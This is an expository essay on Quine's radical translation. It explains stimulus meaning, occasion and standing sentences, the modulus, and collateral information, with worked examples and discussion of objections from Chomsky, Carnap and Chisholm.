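# Observation sentences and stimulus meaning in Quine's radical translation

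## The translator's task and evidence

Radical translation is the translation of a wholly unknown language using only its speakers' behaviour and the circumstances of that behaviour as evidence. The idea comes from Willard Van Orman Quine (1908–2000), an American logician and philosopher who taught at Harvard. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist who has to translate everything the speakers of such a language might say, without an interpreter or a dictionary. He used the case to ask how much of what we ordinarily call a sentence's meaning is based on what people can observe of one another, and he thought that a good deal of it is not.

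Quine wanted to undermine a picture of meaning common among philosophers, on which a sentence expresses a thought or "proposition" and a correct translation expresses the same one. Raatikainen (2005), in *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation*, collects several later passages in which Quine says this. He was not trying to advise fieldworkers. When the philosopher Erik Stenius suggested that a linguist would do better to learn the language from within, Quine answered in *Replies to Smart* (1968), a set of responses to critics, that reading the chapter as a field manual was an embarrassing mistake.

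Quine deliberately makes the case artificial by removing the help translators usually have. A translator from Frisian to English can rely on words that look alike, and one from Hungarian can rely on standard translations that developed over centuries of shared culture. Even on a remote archipelago, one can usually find a chain of people who each half-know the next language. Quine removes this help because it makes translation look like matching two labels to a single meaning, and he wants to find out whether there is any such meaning. He also sets aside the early job of sorting the foreign sounds into distinct units, which does not affect the argument.

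### Why only behaviour counts

With the usual aids gone, the linguist can observe what strikes the speaker's senses and what the speaker then does, vocally or otherwise. Quine's reason for stopping there is a claim about how anyone learns a first language. Take a child learning to say "Red". The adult who approves or corrects the child looks at the same object and sees its colour too. With "Ouch" the adult does not share the pain, and so goes by a wince or a visible blow. The child learns even this word, which speakers apply to something private, through cues that others can check. Since every speaker came to the language by this route, Quine concludes that we can compare meanings only by comparing people's dispositions to respond openly to publicly observable stimulation. (A disposition here is a readiness to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, as solubility is a readiness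 to dissolve in water. It can be there when nobody tests it.)

Commentators disagree about the basis for this restriction. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, derives it from Quine's physicalism, the view that nothing changes without some physical change, and from the claim that the physical facts relevant to translation are facts about observable behaviour. Raatikainen thinks this ties the thesis too closely to physicalism. Quine's late remark that one could believe in as many mental entities as one liked without disturbing the argument supports this objection. So does the preface to *Word and Object*, which derives the restriction from language learning without mentioning physics. A broader commitment underlies both readings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, Quine held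 philosophy to science's standards of evidence, and so wanted evidence that several observers can inspect together.

Quine's behaviourism is weak, so the thought experiment cannot be dismissed just by calling it behaviourist and adding that psychology gave up behaviourism long ago. He had no objection to inborn mechanisms for learning language, however elaborate, and told the linguist Noam Chomsky so in his 1968 reply. He denied that anyone is born with a language or picks one up by telepathy. He also did not limit the evidence to a speaker's yes and no. In a passage that Raatikainen quotes, the evidence includes blushing, stammering, running away, and a people's customs and rites.

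The argument still has a gap. Even if learners have only public evidence, it does not obviously follow that meaning contains nothing beyond what that evidence fixes, because all human learners might share an inborn tendency to favour one reading of the evidence where several would fit. Quine would count such a tendency only so far as it shows up in dispositions to overt behaviour. Readers who think a shared tendency could make one translation right, even if it never affected anything a speaker would do, will disagree with him.

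### Whole sentences first

The linguist's first translations pair whole sentences, though many of these sentences are one word long. A speaker can agree or disagree with "Rabbit" when it means "There's a rabbit". The term "rabbit", as it occurs inside longer sentences, makes no claim to agree or disagree with. Quine writes "Gavagai" for the sentence and "gavagai" for the term, and in his reply to Stenius he complained that Stenius had conflated them. The distinction matters because evidence that is enough to match the sentences may not settle what the term refers to.

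Sentences differ in how directly experience bears on them. According to holism, most sentences can be tested only as part of a body of theory, because they have no observable consequences on their own. The linguist cannot begin with a whole theory in an unknown language and must start with the exceptional sentences, which speakers assent to or dissent from depending on what is happening at the moment.

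Chomsky took this to imply that people learn a language as a stock of memorised sentences. Quine called that absurd. He held that people learn some sentences as wholes, by hearing them in the right circumstances, and build others by putting new words into familiar patterns, and that these two ways of learning were only the beginning.

### From overhearing to asking

The linguist starts with an utterance that the speaker volunteers. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a provisional translation. Stenius thought this would be an amazingly good guess, but Quine thought it was an easy one that might well be wrong, so the linguist then tests it.

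At first the linguist only listens. Putting words into the speaker's mouth risks slanting the results, and to begin with there are hardly any words to put. But listening soon runs into a difficulty that has nothing to do with how patient the linguist is. Suppose, with Quine, that the language has three sentences, S1, S2 and S3, which really do mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". People volunteer one remark at a time. Someone who sees a white rabbit could truly say any of the three and will in fact say one. No two situations are quite alike either, so the notebook will show three separate groups of situations, one for each sentence, with no overlap at all. An invented record makes the trouble visible, along with the cure:

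| In view | Speaker volunteers | Verdict on "S1?" | Verdict on "S2?" | Verdict on "S3?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White rabbit | S3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Brown rabbit | S3 | yes | no | yes |
| Brown dog | S1 | yes | no | no |
| White flower | S2 | no | yes | no |

Someone who had only the second column might reasonably translate S1 as "Dog" and S2 as "Flower". The last three columns rule both out. S1 gets a yes wherever S3 does and in one further case, as "Animal" should, while S2 gets a yes for one rabbit and a no for the other. To fill in those columns the linguist has to take the initiative, put each sentence as a question in each situation, and note whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither. (Four rows would not tell "Animal" from "Mammal", of course. The linguist goes on asking.)

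Chomsky objected that Quine had started with everything a speaker is disposed to say and then shifted to one arbitrarily chosen experiment. He also argued that the wider notion was useless, because the probability that he would utter any given English sentence was not measurably different from the probability that he would utter a given Japanese one. Quine replied that dispositions to assent and dissent are among a speaker's dispositions to speak, and that he was free to pick the informative ones. He also referred Chomsky back to the overlap problem. I think Quine has the stronger argument, and Chomsky's own example supports it. If a translator is very unlikely to hear a particular sentence, that is a reason to ask about it rather than wait for it.

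### Recognising yes and no

The table depends on the linguist being able to tell a yes from a no. Gestures are a poor guide, since the same movement of the head can mean opposite things in different places. Quine supposes that the linguist asks "Gavagai?" when rabbits are in plain view, and in similar cases, and keeps hearing either "Evet" or "Yok". The linguist suspects that these mean yes and no but cannot tell which is which.

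To test which word means yes, the linguist can repeat a sentence straight after the speaker volunteers it. People will generally agree with what they have just said, so if the speaker regularly responds "Evet", then "Evet" is probably yes. The linguist can also try each candidate word as a reply to the speaker's own remarks and see which one leaves the speaker more at ease. Neither test is conclusive, but they yield a working hypothesis, which the linguist can replace if everything built on it goes badly.

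The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka wondered whether some tribe might have no standard expression for assent and dissent. Quine replied that the Germans, the French and the Japanese were three such tribes. Where English uses "yes", German uses "ja" after an affirmative question and "doch" after a negative one, and French uses "oui" and "si" in the same way. The Japanese "hai" corresponds to "yes" after an affirmative question and to "no" after a negative one. The translator's enquiry can therefore continue even if the sign of assent takes several forms or is hard to identify.

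### What prompts a verdict

Once the linguist has settled on signs of assent and dissent, the hypothesis about "Gavagai" is that the speaker will assent to "Gavagai?" in just those conditions of stimulation in which the linguist would assent to "Rabbit?", and likewise for dissent. This is a little too loose. Quine illustrates the problem with a sentence meaning roughly that someone is away tracking a giraffe. If a hunter left this morning to track one, the speaker will assent to the sentence all day, whether a rabbit, a tree, or nothing much is in view. Tomorrow, with the hunter home, the speaker will dissent in front of the same rabbit and the same tree. A list of the scenes that accompany assent would therefore include rabbits and trees, which have nothing to do with whether someone is tracking a giraffe.

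What the linguist needs is the stimulation that prompts the verdict, in a causal sense, and for this there is a test:

1. Ask the sentence and note the verdict.
2. Present a new stimulation.
3. Ask the same sentence again.

If the speaker's verdict reverses when the linguist asks again after a new stimulation, that stimulation prompted the second verdict. A speaker asked "Gavagai?" in an empty clearing will say no, but will say yes if asked again after a rabbit appears. The same rabbit does not change the verdict on the giraffe sentence. Quine adds that in practice the linguist will usually judge by eye, from the way the speaker scans the scene or from a sudden look of recognition. Prompting differs from eliciting, because the rabbit prompts the "Evet" but only the rabbit and the question together elicit it. A sentence's stimulus meaning, as Quine defines it, is the pair of classes of stimulations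 that would prompt assent and dissent.

The giraffe sentence belongs to a large class that Quine calls standing sentences. A speaker who has given a verdict on a standing sentence can repeat it later without a new prompt. A speaker gives a verdict on an occasion sentence only when a present stimulation prompts it, and must be prompted again each time. Quine's examples of occasion sentences are "Gavagai", "Red", "It hurts" and "His face is dirty".

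Experience can also prompt a verdict on a standing sentence. The physicists Michelson and Morley dissented from "There is ether drift" because of what they saw through an interferometer, an instrument that compares beams of light. The first flowers prompt assent to "The crocuses are out" once a year, and the newspaper's arrival does the same for "The *Times* has come" once a day. But someone who saw the crocuses this morning can still assent this evening with the curtains drawn. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes occasion sentences as those that are true on some occasions and false on others. This description is simpler but does not quite work, because the crocus sentence is true in spring and false in autumn, and Quine still counts it as standing.

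The examples range from sentences that may need prompting once in a career to those that may need it once a day, so the boundary between standing and occasion sentences is one of degree. The shorter the interval before a sentence can need prompting again, the closer it is to being an occasion sentence. To draw a line, Quine has to limit how long a single present stimulation may last. He calls this limit the modulus and leaves its length to convenience. A sentence whose verdict lapses just within the modulus is an occasion sentence, but would count as standing if the modulus were slightly shorter. The modulus also separates using a language from having learned it. If someone who watched a man shoot last year now points to him, unarmed, and says "That man shoots well", the present stimulation is a glimpse of a familiar face, and watching him shoot belongs to the speaker's past.

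### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose that the linguist has asked "Gavagai?" many times and the speaker's answers have always fitted the translation "Rabbit". The translation could still be wrong, because the sample is finite and the scenes that the linguist treated as alike were only roughly alike. The same doubt applies to any generalisation from cases. There is a fact about what would prompt this speaker's assent, whether or not the linguist has guessed it.

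Quine thinks much of the remaining translation is uncertain in another way. To get beyond sentences like "Gavagai", the linguist has to divide utterances into words and guess which English words or constructions correspond to the foreign ones. Quine calls these guesses analytical hypotheses. Two linguists could make different guesses that each fit everything the speakers would ever do, yet produce incompatible translations of the same sentence. Quine writes that such a guess does not even have "an objective matter to be right or wrong about". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this constitutive rather than epistemological scepticism, because the claim is that there is no determinate meaning, not that the linguist lacks a way to discover it.

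One objection is that physical theory also goes beyond all possible observations, yet we do not conclude that there are no facts about electrons. Chomsky read Quine as forbidding linguists the kind of tentative theory that physicists are allowed. Quine accepted the comparison and took it further. He supposes that current physics is true and adds every other truth about nature, including those nobody will ever discover. These truths would include each speaker's dispositions, so they would settle what prompts assent to "Gavagai?". They would not determine which of two translation schemes to choose if both fit all those dispositions equally well. The complete truth would presumably also describe every speaker's brain, and here the argument depends on the restriction to behaviour. Quine allows that a bilingual may have a private way of pairing sentences in the nerves, but a second bilingual could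 pair them differently and still speak each language just as the first does.

The line between the two kinds of doubt is less sharp than it appears in the 1960 text. Everything the linguist learns about "Gavagai" depends on first deciding which responses count as yes and no. In his reply to Hintikka, Quine conceded that this decision is on a par with the later analytical hypotheses. It differs from them only in coming first, and any indeterminacy in it carries over to all the results. Quine also accepted a remark by his Harvard colleague Burton Dreben that indeterminacy comes in degrees. The translation of "Gavagai" is therefore a matter of fact only given a prior decision about the signs of assent and dissent.

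With that qualification, Quine holds that speakers' dispositions settle the translation of a small part of logic and of sentences tied directly to shared stimulation. Those dispositions allow rival translations of most theoretical sentences, such as "Neutrinos lack mass".

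## Stimulus meaning defined

Quine turned the test for prompting, in which the linguist asks the same question before and after a new stimulation, into a definition. Take a speaker, a sentence S and a stimulation σ (the Greek letter sigma). Then σ belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of S for that speaker if and only if there is some stimulation σ′ for which the following would happen:

1. The speaker undergoes σ′, the linguist asks S, and the speaker dissents.
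2. The speaker then undergoes σ, the linguist asks S again, and the speaker assents.

The first step keeps out stimulations that merely accompany a yes, like the rabbit in the giraffe example. Swapping "dissents" and "assents" gives the negative stimulus meaning. The stimulus meaning of S is the ordered pair of these two classes, with the affirmative class first:

SM(S) = ⟨Σ⁺(S), Σ⁻(S)⟩

Stimulus meaning is an ordered pair, with the stimulations that prompt assent first and those that prompt dissent second. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the set of all stimulations that prompt assent or dissent, which reads as a single class. On that description, "Rabbit" and "No rabbit" would have the same stimulus meaning, because any stimulation that prompts assent to one prompts dissent from the other.

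A stimulus meaning is relative to a speaker, a time and a modulus, which is the limit on how long a stimulation can last. Quine's full label for a stimulus meaning includes all three, along with the sentence, and states the modulus in seconds. He includes the time because people change their habits, and the modulus because a longer limit includes more stimulations. Dolan (1967), in *A Note on Quine's Theory of Radical Translation*, lists the speaker's age, personality, health, beliefs, attention and sharpness of senses among the things that affect stimulus meaning.

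Quine holds that no stimulation can belong to both classes. If the same stimulation prompts a yes today and a no tomorrow, he concludes that the sentence has changed its meaning for the speaker, and assigns the stimulation to the affirmative class for today and the negative class for tomorrow. This handles changes between dates, but not a stimulation whose effect depends on what came just before it. Suppose the sentence is "Bright" and the stimulation is a dim lamp. The speaker would say yes to the lamp after darkness and no after a floodlight. Both are true of the speaker at the same time, so under a literal reading of the definition the lamp belongs to both classes. One repair is to exclude from both classes any stimulation that could prompt either verdict. The lamp by itself would then belong to neither class, while the longer stimulation of darkness followed by the lamp could still belong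 to the affirmative one.

### Six stimulations and two sentences

Suppose that a linguist asks one speaker "Rabbit?" and "Animal?" after each of six stimulations and gets these answers:

| Stimulation | "Rabbit?" | "Animal?" |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view of a rabbit | yes | yes |
| Glimpse of long ears in the grass | no verdict | yes |
| Papier-mâché rabbit | yes | yes |
| Cat | no | yes |
| Darkness | no | no |
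| Stunning flash | no verdict | no verdict |

The two-query test works on any suitable pair of rows. The speaker says no to "Rabbit?" in darkness and yes when a rabbit then comes into clear view, so the clear view belongs to the affirmative class. Going from the rabbit to the cat turns a yes into a no, which puts the cat in the negative class. For these six stimulations the results are:

- "Rabbit": affirmative {clear rabbit, papier-mâché rabbit}, negative {cat, darkness}
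- "Animal": affirmative {clear rabbit, ears, papier-mâché rabbit, cat}, negative {darkness}

Everything that prompts a yes to "Rabbit" also prompts a yes to "Animal", and everything that prompts a no to "Animal" also prompts a no to "Rabbit", as one would expect if rabbits are animals. The cat alone shows that the sentences differ in stimulus meaning, because it prompts opposite answers to them. The ears alone also show this, because they prompt a yes to one sentence and neither a yes nor a no to the other.

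A more cautious speaker might answer the same way except in the dark, where she says she can't tell. Her affirmative class for "Rabbit" is the same as the first speaker's, but her negative class contains only the cat. Since a speaker can withhold a verdict, neither class determines the other. Quine therefore thinks a translator can do better by comparing whole stimulus meanings than only what prompts a yes. He also considered grading verdicts by how doubtful they are, as measured by the speaker's reaction time, but left this out to keep the exposition simple.

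The full classes are far larger than these. Dolan calls them infinite, or at least colossal, and thinks that estimating them reliably for each speaker is immensely difficult, but for technical rather than conceptual reasons.

### Why stimulations and not rabbits

The speaker in the table says yes to the papier-mâché rabbit, which is a mistake by ordinary standards but not under the definition. If the model is good enough, and its pose, distance and lighting match those of a real rabbit, the same pattern of light reaches the speaker's eye from both. The first and third rows would then record the same stimulation. Conversely, a single rabbit can prompt different verdicts as the angle, the light or the contrast with the background changes. So the linguist comparing "Gavagai" with "Rabbit" has to match stimulations rather than animals.

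The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this choice to Quine's view that philosophy should start from scientific findings, including that information about the world reaches us only through our sensory receptors. But it then says the speaker and the translator have the same stimulation, "that is, the presence of a rabbit". This blurs the distinction between the stimulation and the rabbit, since the papier-mâché model can produce the stimulation when there is no rabbit.

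In 1960 Quine located stimulations at the surface of the body. A visual stimulation is a pattern of coloured light striking the eye, and the other senses have their own patterns, which can occur separately or in combination. He stopped at the surface because each person's nerves reflect a private history of learning, while the linguist is interested in the usage a community teaches its members. Other people can also check roughly what light is reaching a speaker's eyes by noticing which way the speaker is facing and where things are. They can't check it in microscopic detail, but Quine thought it reasonable for the linguist to conjecture that exactly the same pattern would prompt a yes to both the native sentence and its translation.

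Quine later changed what he counted as a stimulation. Kemp (2022), in *Observation Sentences Revisited*, quotes a 1996 restatement in which a stimulation is the near-simultaneous firing of some of the subject's receptors. According to Kemp, Quine eventually found the word "stimulation" awkward and proposed "neural intakes" instead. The new definition makes it harder to say how two people could share a stimulation, since their receptors differ.

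A stimulation also has to last for some time. Quine credits his former student, the philosopher Donald Davidson, with the difficulty that requires this. Suppose someone flashes the image of a rabbit for an instant in the middle of a film of an empty field. A viewer might not say yes to "Rabbit?", although the same image would have helped to prompt a yes as part of a longer shot of a rabbit. So there is no answer to whether the momentary image by itself favours the sentence. Momentary images would also be useless for sentences about movement. Quine therefore takes stimulations to be patterns that change over time, of every duration up to the modulus. In the ideal experiment, the speaker wears a blindfold before and after each stimulation, which gives it a clear beginning and end.

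Each visual stimulation takes in the whole scene. A speaker who says yes to "Fine weather" is not responding to any particular part of the view, and one who says no to "Rabbit" may be looking at a scene with no rabbit in it. Using whole scenes also removes the need for a separate account of attention. Someone may overlook a rabbit at the edge of their vision but notice it at once in the centre, and Quine can treat these as two different patterns of stimulation, only one of which prompts a yes.

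Quine treats stimulations as repeatable, so that the same one can occur twice, much as a tune can. This lets us say that two speakers respond to the same stimulation, but he thought we could reword such talk. His main reason concerns the word "would". The affirmative class contains stimulations that would prompt assent if they occurred, and most of them never will. If its members were dated events, the class would have to contain events that never happen, along with all their exact duplicates, which never happen either. Quine saw no sensible way to say how many duplicates there are. Treating stimulations as types avoids the question, because each type counts once, however often it occurs and even if it never does.

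"Would prompt" expresses a disposition. Quine presumed that it was some condition of the body's structure which, like an allergy, nobody yet understood. In a later chapter of *Word and Object*, he tries to do without "would" by paraphrasing "*x* is soluble" as follows, where M*xy* means that *x* and *y* are alike in molecular structure:

∃*y* (M*xy* and *y* dissolves)

This is a reasonable account of sugar, because some lump of sugar somewhere does get wet. It is harder to apply to stimulus meaning, which includes stimulations that no one ever receives, so no similar speaker ever responds to them. But Quine does not insist on a paraphrase in every case. He is willing to accept particular disposition terms into science on their merits, and suggests that "stimulus-synonymous" (having the same stimulus meaning) would be one of them. He relies on a neural condition that he presumes people acquire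 in learning the language. He also warns that the less we know about the structure behind a disposition, the more our talk of it depends on a vague assumption that other things are equal.

### Where the definition misfires

If a speaker is already stunned when the linguist asks a question, every sentence has an empty stimulus meaning for that speaker. Quine calls this result unnatural but harmless, since nobody needs to translate a person in that state. The flash in the table is more troublesome. It stuns an alert speaker into silence, and so belongs to neither of that speaker's classes for "Rabbit". A hardier speaker might say no, and the two would then differ in stimulus meaning even though they understand "Rabbit" in the same way and know the same things about rabbits.

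A speaker may also misjudge why the linguist is asking. Quine took an example from the anthropologist Raymond Firth, in which a speaker plainly sees a rabbit's ears but says no to "Gavagai?" because the rabbit is in no position to be shot. The speaker has taken a question about what is there as a question about hunting. By the definition, this view of the ears goes into the negative class, just as a view of a cat would. Requiring that the speaker understand the linguist's purpose would bring in a judgement about what the speaker thinks, the kind of judgement the definition was supposed to avoid.

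A long modulus causes another problem. If it is an hour, one stimulation could be a lesson in which a teacher persuades the speaker to call cats "rabbits", followed by a view of a cat. The speaker would then say yes to "Rabbit?", so this stimulation belongs to the affirmative class for "Rabbit" even before the lesson, when the speaker still uses the word in the ordinary way. Shortening the modulus helps only up to a point. Quine noticed that a glimpse of a bachelor friend, together with a plea to redefine "bachelor", could affect the answer to "Bachelor?". He said it was not easy to find a behavioural test that would exclude such cases, and left the problem unsolved. The modulus also can't be so short that the speaker has no time to see anything move.

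Sentence length also matters. A speaker might assent to a short sentence but get lost in a long one that we would like to count as its synonym. Quine proposes testing only short sentences and extending the results by analogy. If two ways of building sentences always give the same stimulus meaning when applied to the same short parts, it is natural to treat them as equivalent when the parts are long.

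Quine responded to these misfires by changing his account of the translator's job rather than adding exceptions to the definition. He thought the definition already identified what the linguist investigates, namely everything that would prompt the speaker to say yes or no. On the new account, the translator looks for stimulus meanings that are close enough and explains away the remaining differences as interference. This seems to describe correctly what a sensible linguist would do, since nobody would give up "Rabbit" as a translation because of one stunned informant. But the translator then has to judge which differences to ignore, and the definition gives no rule for that.

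### Asking about described cases

Rudolf Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, had proposed a different way of testing claims about meaning. He imagined a linguist studying the German of a man named Karl. The linguist can find out which things Karl will call "Pferd", which he will refuse to call that, and which leave him undecided. Suppose one dictionary translates the word as "horse" and another as "horse or unicorn". There are no unicorns, so Karl's answers about actual animals fit both entries equally well. Carnap took Quine's earlier work to imply that the choice between them was not a question of fact.

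Carnap answered that the linguist can ask Karl about possible cases too. The linguist can describe an animal like a horse but with a single horn on its forehead, point to a horse and describe the difference, or show Karl a picture. If Karl would call such an animal a "Pferd", this supports the second entry, and if he refuses, it supports the first. Carnap used the same method to show why a dictionary is wrong to translate "Einhorn" as "goblin" and "Kobold" as "unicorn". Neither word applies to anything that exists, but Karl would certainly not apply them to the same descriptions.

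Quine could keep this advantage. A horse with a convincing false horn would prompt a yes to "Unicorn?" and not to "Goblin?", and that stimulation belongs to the relevant class even if no one ever stages it. He also thought that stimulus meaning made Carnap's method more definite. Carnap's method has to exclude some descriptions, since asking Karl whether he would call a unicorn an "Einhorn" would be useless after describing it to him as an "Einhorn". Carnap had suggested varying a specimen's size, shape and colour, but had not specified exactly which descriptions to allow. Using stimulations instead removes the need to choose descriptions.

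Quine's linguist judges what the speaker would say after a certain stimulation, whereas Carnap's procedure also asks Karl himself to consider an imaginary case. Carnap saw nothing mysterious in this, because people discuss plans, dreams and fairy tales every day. Quine agreed that a linguist who could ask questions about imaginary cases would do so, because it is a quick way to estimate stimulus meanings. But to ask them, the linguist must already know how to say "like a horse", "only one" and "in the middle" in the speaker's language, and a linguist starting radical translation does not. Even using the picture requires the speaker to understand that the question is about the kind of animal shown, not the paper.

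A linguist can learn things by describing a case to a speaker that appearances alone would not reveal. For example, Karl could say whether an animal that looks, sounds and feels exactly like a horse but descends from cattle is a "Pferd". It is doubtful, though, whether his answer would report how he already uses the word or settle the matter on the spot. Carnap discussed a similar problem with "Mensch", the word for a human being. Karl may have no answer when asked about a creature halfway between man and lion, because he has never needed one. Carnap counted this as vagueness in what the word means for Karl.

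Carnap took a word's meaning for Karl to be, roughly, the condition an object must satisfy for Karl to be willing to apply the word to it, rather than a list of the objects to which he applies it. To allow for vagueness, Carnap used a pair of conditions, one for affirming the word of something and one for denying it, which resembles Quine's pair of classes. But Carnap's are conditions on objects, so his account is open to an objection from Roderick Chisholm in *Perceiving*. If Karl mistakes a fox for a dog and says yes to "Hund?", the fox satisfies the condition for being called a "Hund" and so counts as falling under Karl's word for dogs.

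Chisholm considers requiring only that the object satisfy the condition more often than not. But if this was the only fox Karl ever met, we would have to conclude that it does not fall under his word "Fuchs". The obvious remaining repair is to say that Karl applies "Hund" to what he *believes* to be a dog, but belief is the kind of psychological notion that a purely behavioural definition was supposed to avoid. According to Chisholm, Carnap later conceded that one should define what a word designates in terms of belief.

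Quine's definition still works when Karl mistakes a fox for a dog. The sight of the fox belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of "Hund" for Karl, and if it would also fool an English speaker, it belongs to that of "Dog" too, so the sentences still match. Quine can allow this because he is not trying to say which things are dogs according to Karl. The drawback is that nothing in the stimulus meaning identifies Karl's answer as a mistake.

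### Why standing sentences fare worse

The definition works best for occasion sentences such as "Rabbit". Apart from misfires like the lamp, the only stimulations that fall outside both classes are those that prevent a verdict, such as a poor glimpse or a shock. For a standing sentence, stimulations that make no difference to the verdict also fall outside both classes, like the rabbit in the giraffe example. So the stimulus meaning of an occasion sentence covers all the verdicts the speaker is ready to give on it, while that of a standing sentence may omit most of them.

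Stimulus meaning can also change when the speaker merely learns something. Suppose at breakfast the speaker believes the flower beds are bare. Looking at the kitchen table, the speaker says no to "The crocuses are out". A distant patch of purple then prompts a yes, so it belongs to the affirmative class. By evening the speaker has seen the flowers close up and says yes whatever is in view. To get a no first, the linguist would need something drastic, such as a neighbour confessing that the flowers were plastic. A distant patch of purple would not restore the yes after that, so it has left the class. Nobody would say the sentence had changed its meaning during the day. "Rabbit" is not affected this way, because having seen one rabbit does not stop the next from prompting a new verdict.

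In the extreme case, both the affirmative and negative classes are empty. Suppose a speaker would say yes to "2 + 2 = 4" after any stimulation that left them able to answer. The affirmative test requires the speaker to dissent first, which no stimulation can make them do, so the affirmative class is empty. The negative class is empty too, since the speaker never dissents. Both classes are also empty for "2 + 2 = 5", to which the same speaker always says no, so by the definition the two sentences have the same stimulus meaning.

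Without the first query, the affirmative class would contain every stimulation that is followed by a yes. This would separate "2 + 2 = 4" from "2 + 2 = 5". But a speaker equally certain of "2 + 2 = 4" and "Paris is in France" would say yes to each after every stimulation that allowed an answer, so those two sentences would not be separated.

Quine expected stimulus meaning to ease the problem that holism creates for the linguist. It isolates what present experience contributes to a speaker's verdict on a single sentence, so the linguist can use it before understanding any other sentence. When present experience contributes hardly anything, as with "Paris is in France", the linguist has to look at how the speaker connects the sentence with others.

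## Observation sentences and background knowledge

Even with "Gavagai", one of the easiest sentences a linguist could start with, a speaker's verdict depends partly on what the speaker already knows. Suppose something moves in the grass, too briefly for anyone to see what it is. A speaker who saw rabbits there ten minutes ago says yes to "Gavagai?". The linguist, who was elsewhere then, would give no verdict on "Rabbit?". The glimpse therefore belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of "Gavagai" for the speaker but not to that of "Rabbit" for the linguist, although "Rabbit" is a good translation. Quine uses the term "collateral information" for whatever a speaker knows about the world, beyond the present stimulation, that affects the verdict.

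The linguist can rule out this case by asking on other days and asking other people, who will not all have seen rabbits in that spot. This does not work for knowledge that all local speakers share. Quine imagines a local rabbit-fly, an idea he owed to Davidson. The fly has long wings and an erratic flight, and local people know that it stays near rabbits. Any local speaker who glimpses an animal poorly but sees the fly well will say yes to "Gavagai?" on any day. The linguist, who has never heard of the fly, will not say yes to "Rabbit?" after seeing the same things.

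Speakers also rely on one another's words. Suppose a bystander points at something indistinct and says "Gavagai". The speaker trusts the bystander and says yes to "Gavagai?". Most English speakers would learn nothing from the remark, so the same scene, remark included, would not prompt them to say yes to "Rabbit?". No linguist would be misled by this, but the stimulus meanings of the two sentences still differ even if the linguist avoids such scenes, because a stimulus meaning includes every stimulation that would prompt a verdict, whether or not it ever occurs.

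Ideally, the affirmative stimulus meaning of "Gavagai" would contain only stimulations that would prompt a yes from someone who understood the sentence and knew nothing else relevant. This is hard to arrange when the bystander says "Gavagai", because we would have to subtract the speaker's understanding of that remark, and the speaker must understand the same sentence to answer the linguist.

### Change of meaning or new information

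Quine thinks that the difficulty goes deeper, and that where everyone shares the information there is nothing to subtract. Let Σ be the stimulations that supposedly suffice for a yes to "Gavagai" through understanding alone, such as clear views of rabbits. Let Σ′ be those that supposedly suffice only with the help of some widely shared information C. In the example, Σ′ contains the poor glimpses with a fly nearby, and C is the fact that these flies keep near rabbits. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

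1. Someone who separates meaning from information will say that "Gavagai" kept its meaning when people learned C, and that the stimulations in Σ′ prompt a yes only because people know C.
2. Someone else could say that when people learned C they found it convenient to change what "Gavagai" means, so that Σ′ now suffices outright, just as Σ does.
3. The two accounts agree about every verdict. On both, people said yes only after Σ before they learned C, and have said yes after either Σ or Σ′ since.
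4. A complete history of how people learned C would not favour either account, because the meaning could have changed step by step as the information spread.
5. Speakers' dispositions to give verdicts are the only facts that could make one account right and the other wrong.

So neither account is right to the exclusion of the other. There is only a changing set of dispositions to say yes or no, and Quine compares the worldly knowledge in them to a dissolved substance that nobody can precipitate out.

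Watching which verdicts people withdraw does not break the tie. A speaker who said yes because of the fly will withdraw it if a closer look shows that the animal beside the fly was a squirrel, which suggests that the fly was only a sign of rabbits and not part of the meaning of "Gavagai". But a speaker who gets a clear view of a rabbit and then discovers that it is made of papier-mâché will also withdraw the yes, even though a clear view was supposed to suffice by meaning alone. Withdrawals therefore show at most that people give up some verdicts more readily than others. This is a difference of degree, so it does not mark the boundary between Σ and Σ′. The fifth premise is easier to resist. Someone who thinks that a speaker's meaning is more than a set of dispositions can accept the other four and still hold that one of the two accounts is true.

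Shared information is therefore another reason why Quine has the linguist settle for an approximate match between the stimulus meanings of "Gavagai" and "Rabbit". If the rabbit-fly causes puzzling answers only now and then, the linguist sets them aside and hopes to explain them later, after learning to ask more sophisticated questions in the language.

Much of the linguist's confidence comes from the expectation that people who live among rabbits will have a short expression for them. In practice, then, the linguist will hear "Gavagai" once, run a couple of trials to rule out "White" and "Animal", and write down "Rabbit". Quine made his linguist unlucky and unnaturally careful only to find out what difference collateral information makes in theory.

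### Degrees of observationality

Collateral information affects some sentences much less than others. A lamp can make a white wall look red, and someone who knows about the lamp will say no to "Red?" where a newcomer says yes. Such cases are rarer for "Red" than for "Rabbit", since a patch of fur, a rustle or a fly may be enough for a person with the right background to say yes to "Rabbit?". "Bachelor" is at the other extreme from "Red". It is an occasion sentence because the sight of a friend's face prompts a yes to it, but the face only identifies the man, and the speaker relies on what they have heard about him to judge that he is a bachelor.

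Quine first describes observation sentences as occasion sentences whose stimulus meanings do not vary at all under the influence of collateral information. But he has just argued that no experiment separates such information from meaning, so he looks for a sign of its influence that a linguist could detect. The sign he chooses is disagreement between speakers. Stimulus meaning is relative to one speaker at one time, and people differ in what they have seen and heard. If these differences affect their verdicts on a sentence, its stimulus meaning will vary from one person to the next. An occasion sentence is therefore more observational for a community the more nearly its stimulus meanings for different speakers coincide. "Red" ranks high, "Rabbit" a little lower, and "Bachelor" very low.

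Comparing speakers' stimulus meanings does not reveal background knowledge that they all share. If all the local people know that the rabbit-fly indicates a rabbit nearby, their stimulus meanings for "Gavagai" still coincide, and the sentence counts as no less observational. Quine accepts this because, on his view, there is no fact about how much of that agreement comes from meaning rather than from shared knowledge.

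Not every disagreement comes from collateral information, either. Two people may differ over whether a reddish-orange tile is red just because the word is vague. Quine suggests two ways to tell the difference. As the tiles shade from red to orange, disagreement due to vagueness grows smoothly, whereas the effects of information are irregular. People also hesitate over borderline tiles. If the linguist gave less weight to slow answers, differences due to vagueness would hardly count. (Languages also divide up the colours differently, so a foreign language may have no simple sentence that matches "Red".)

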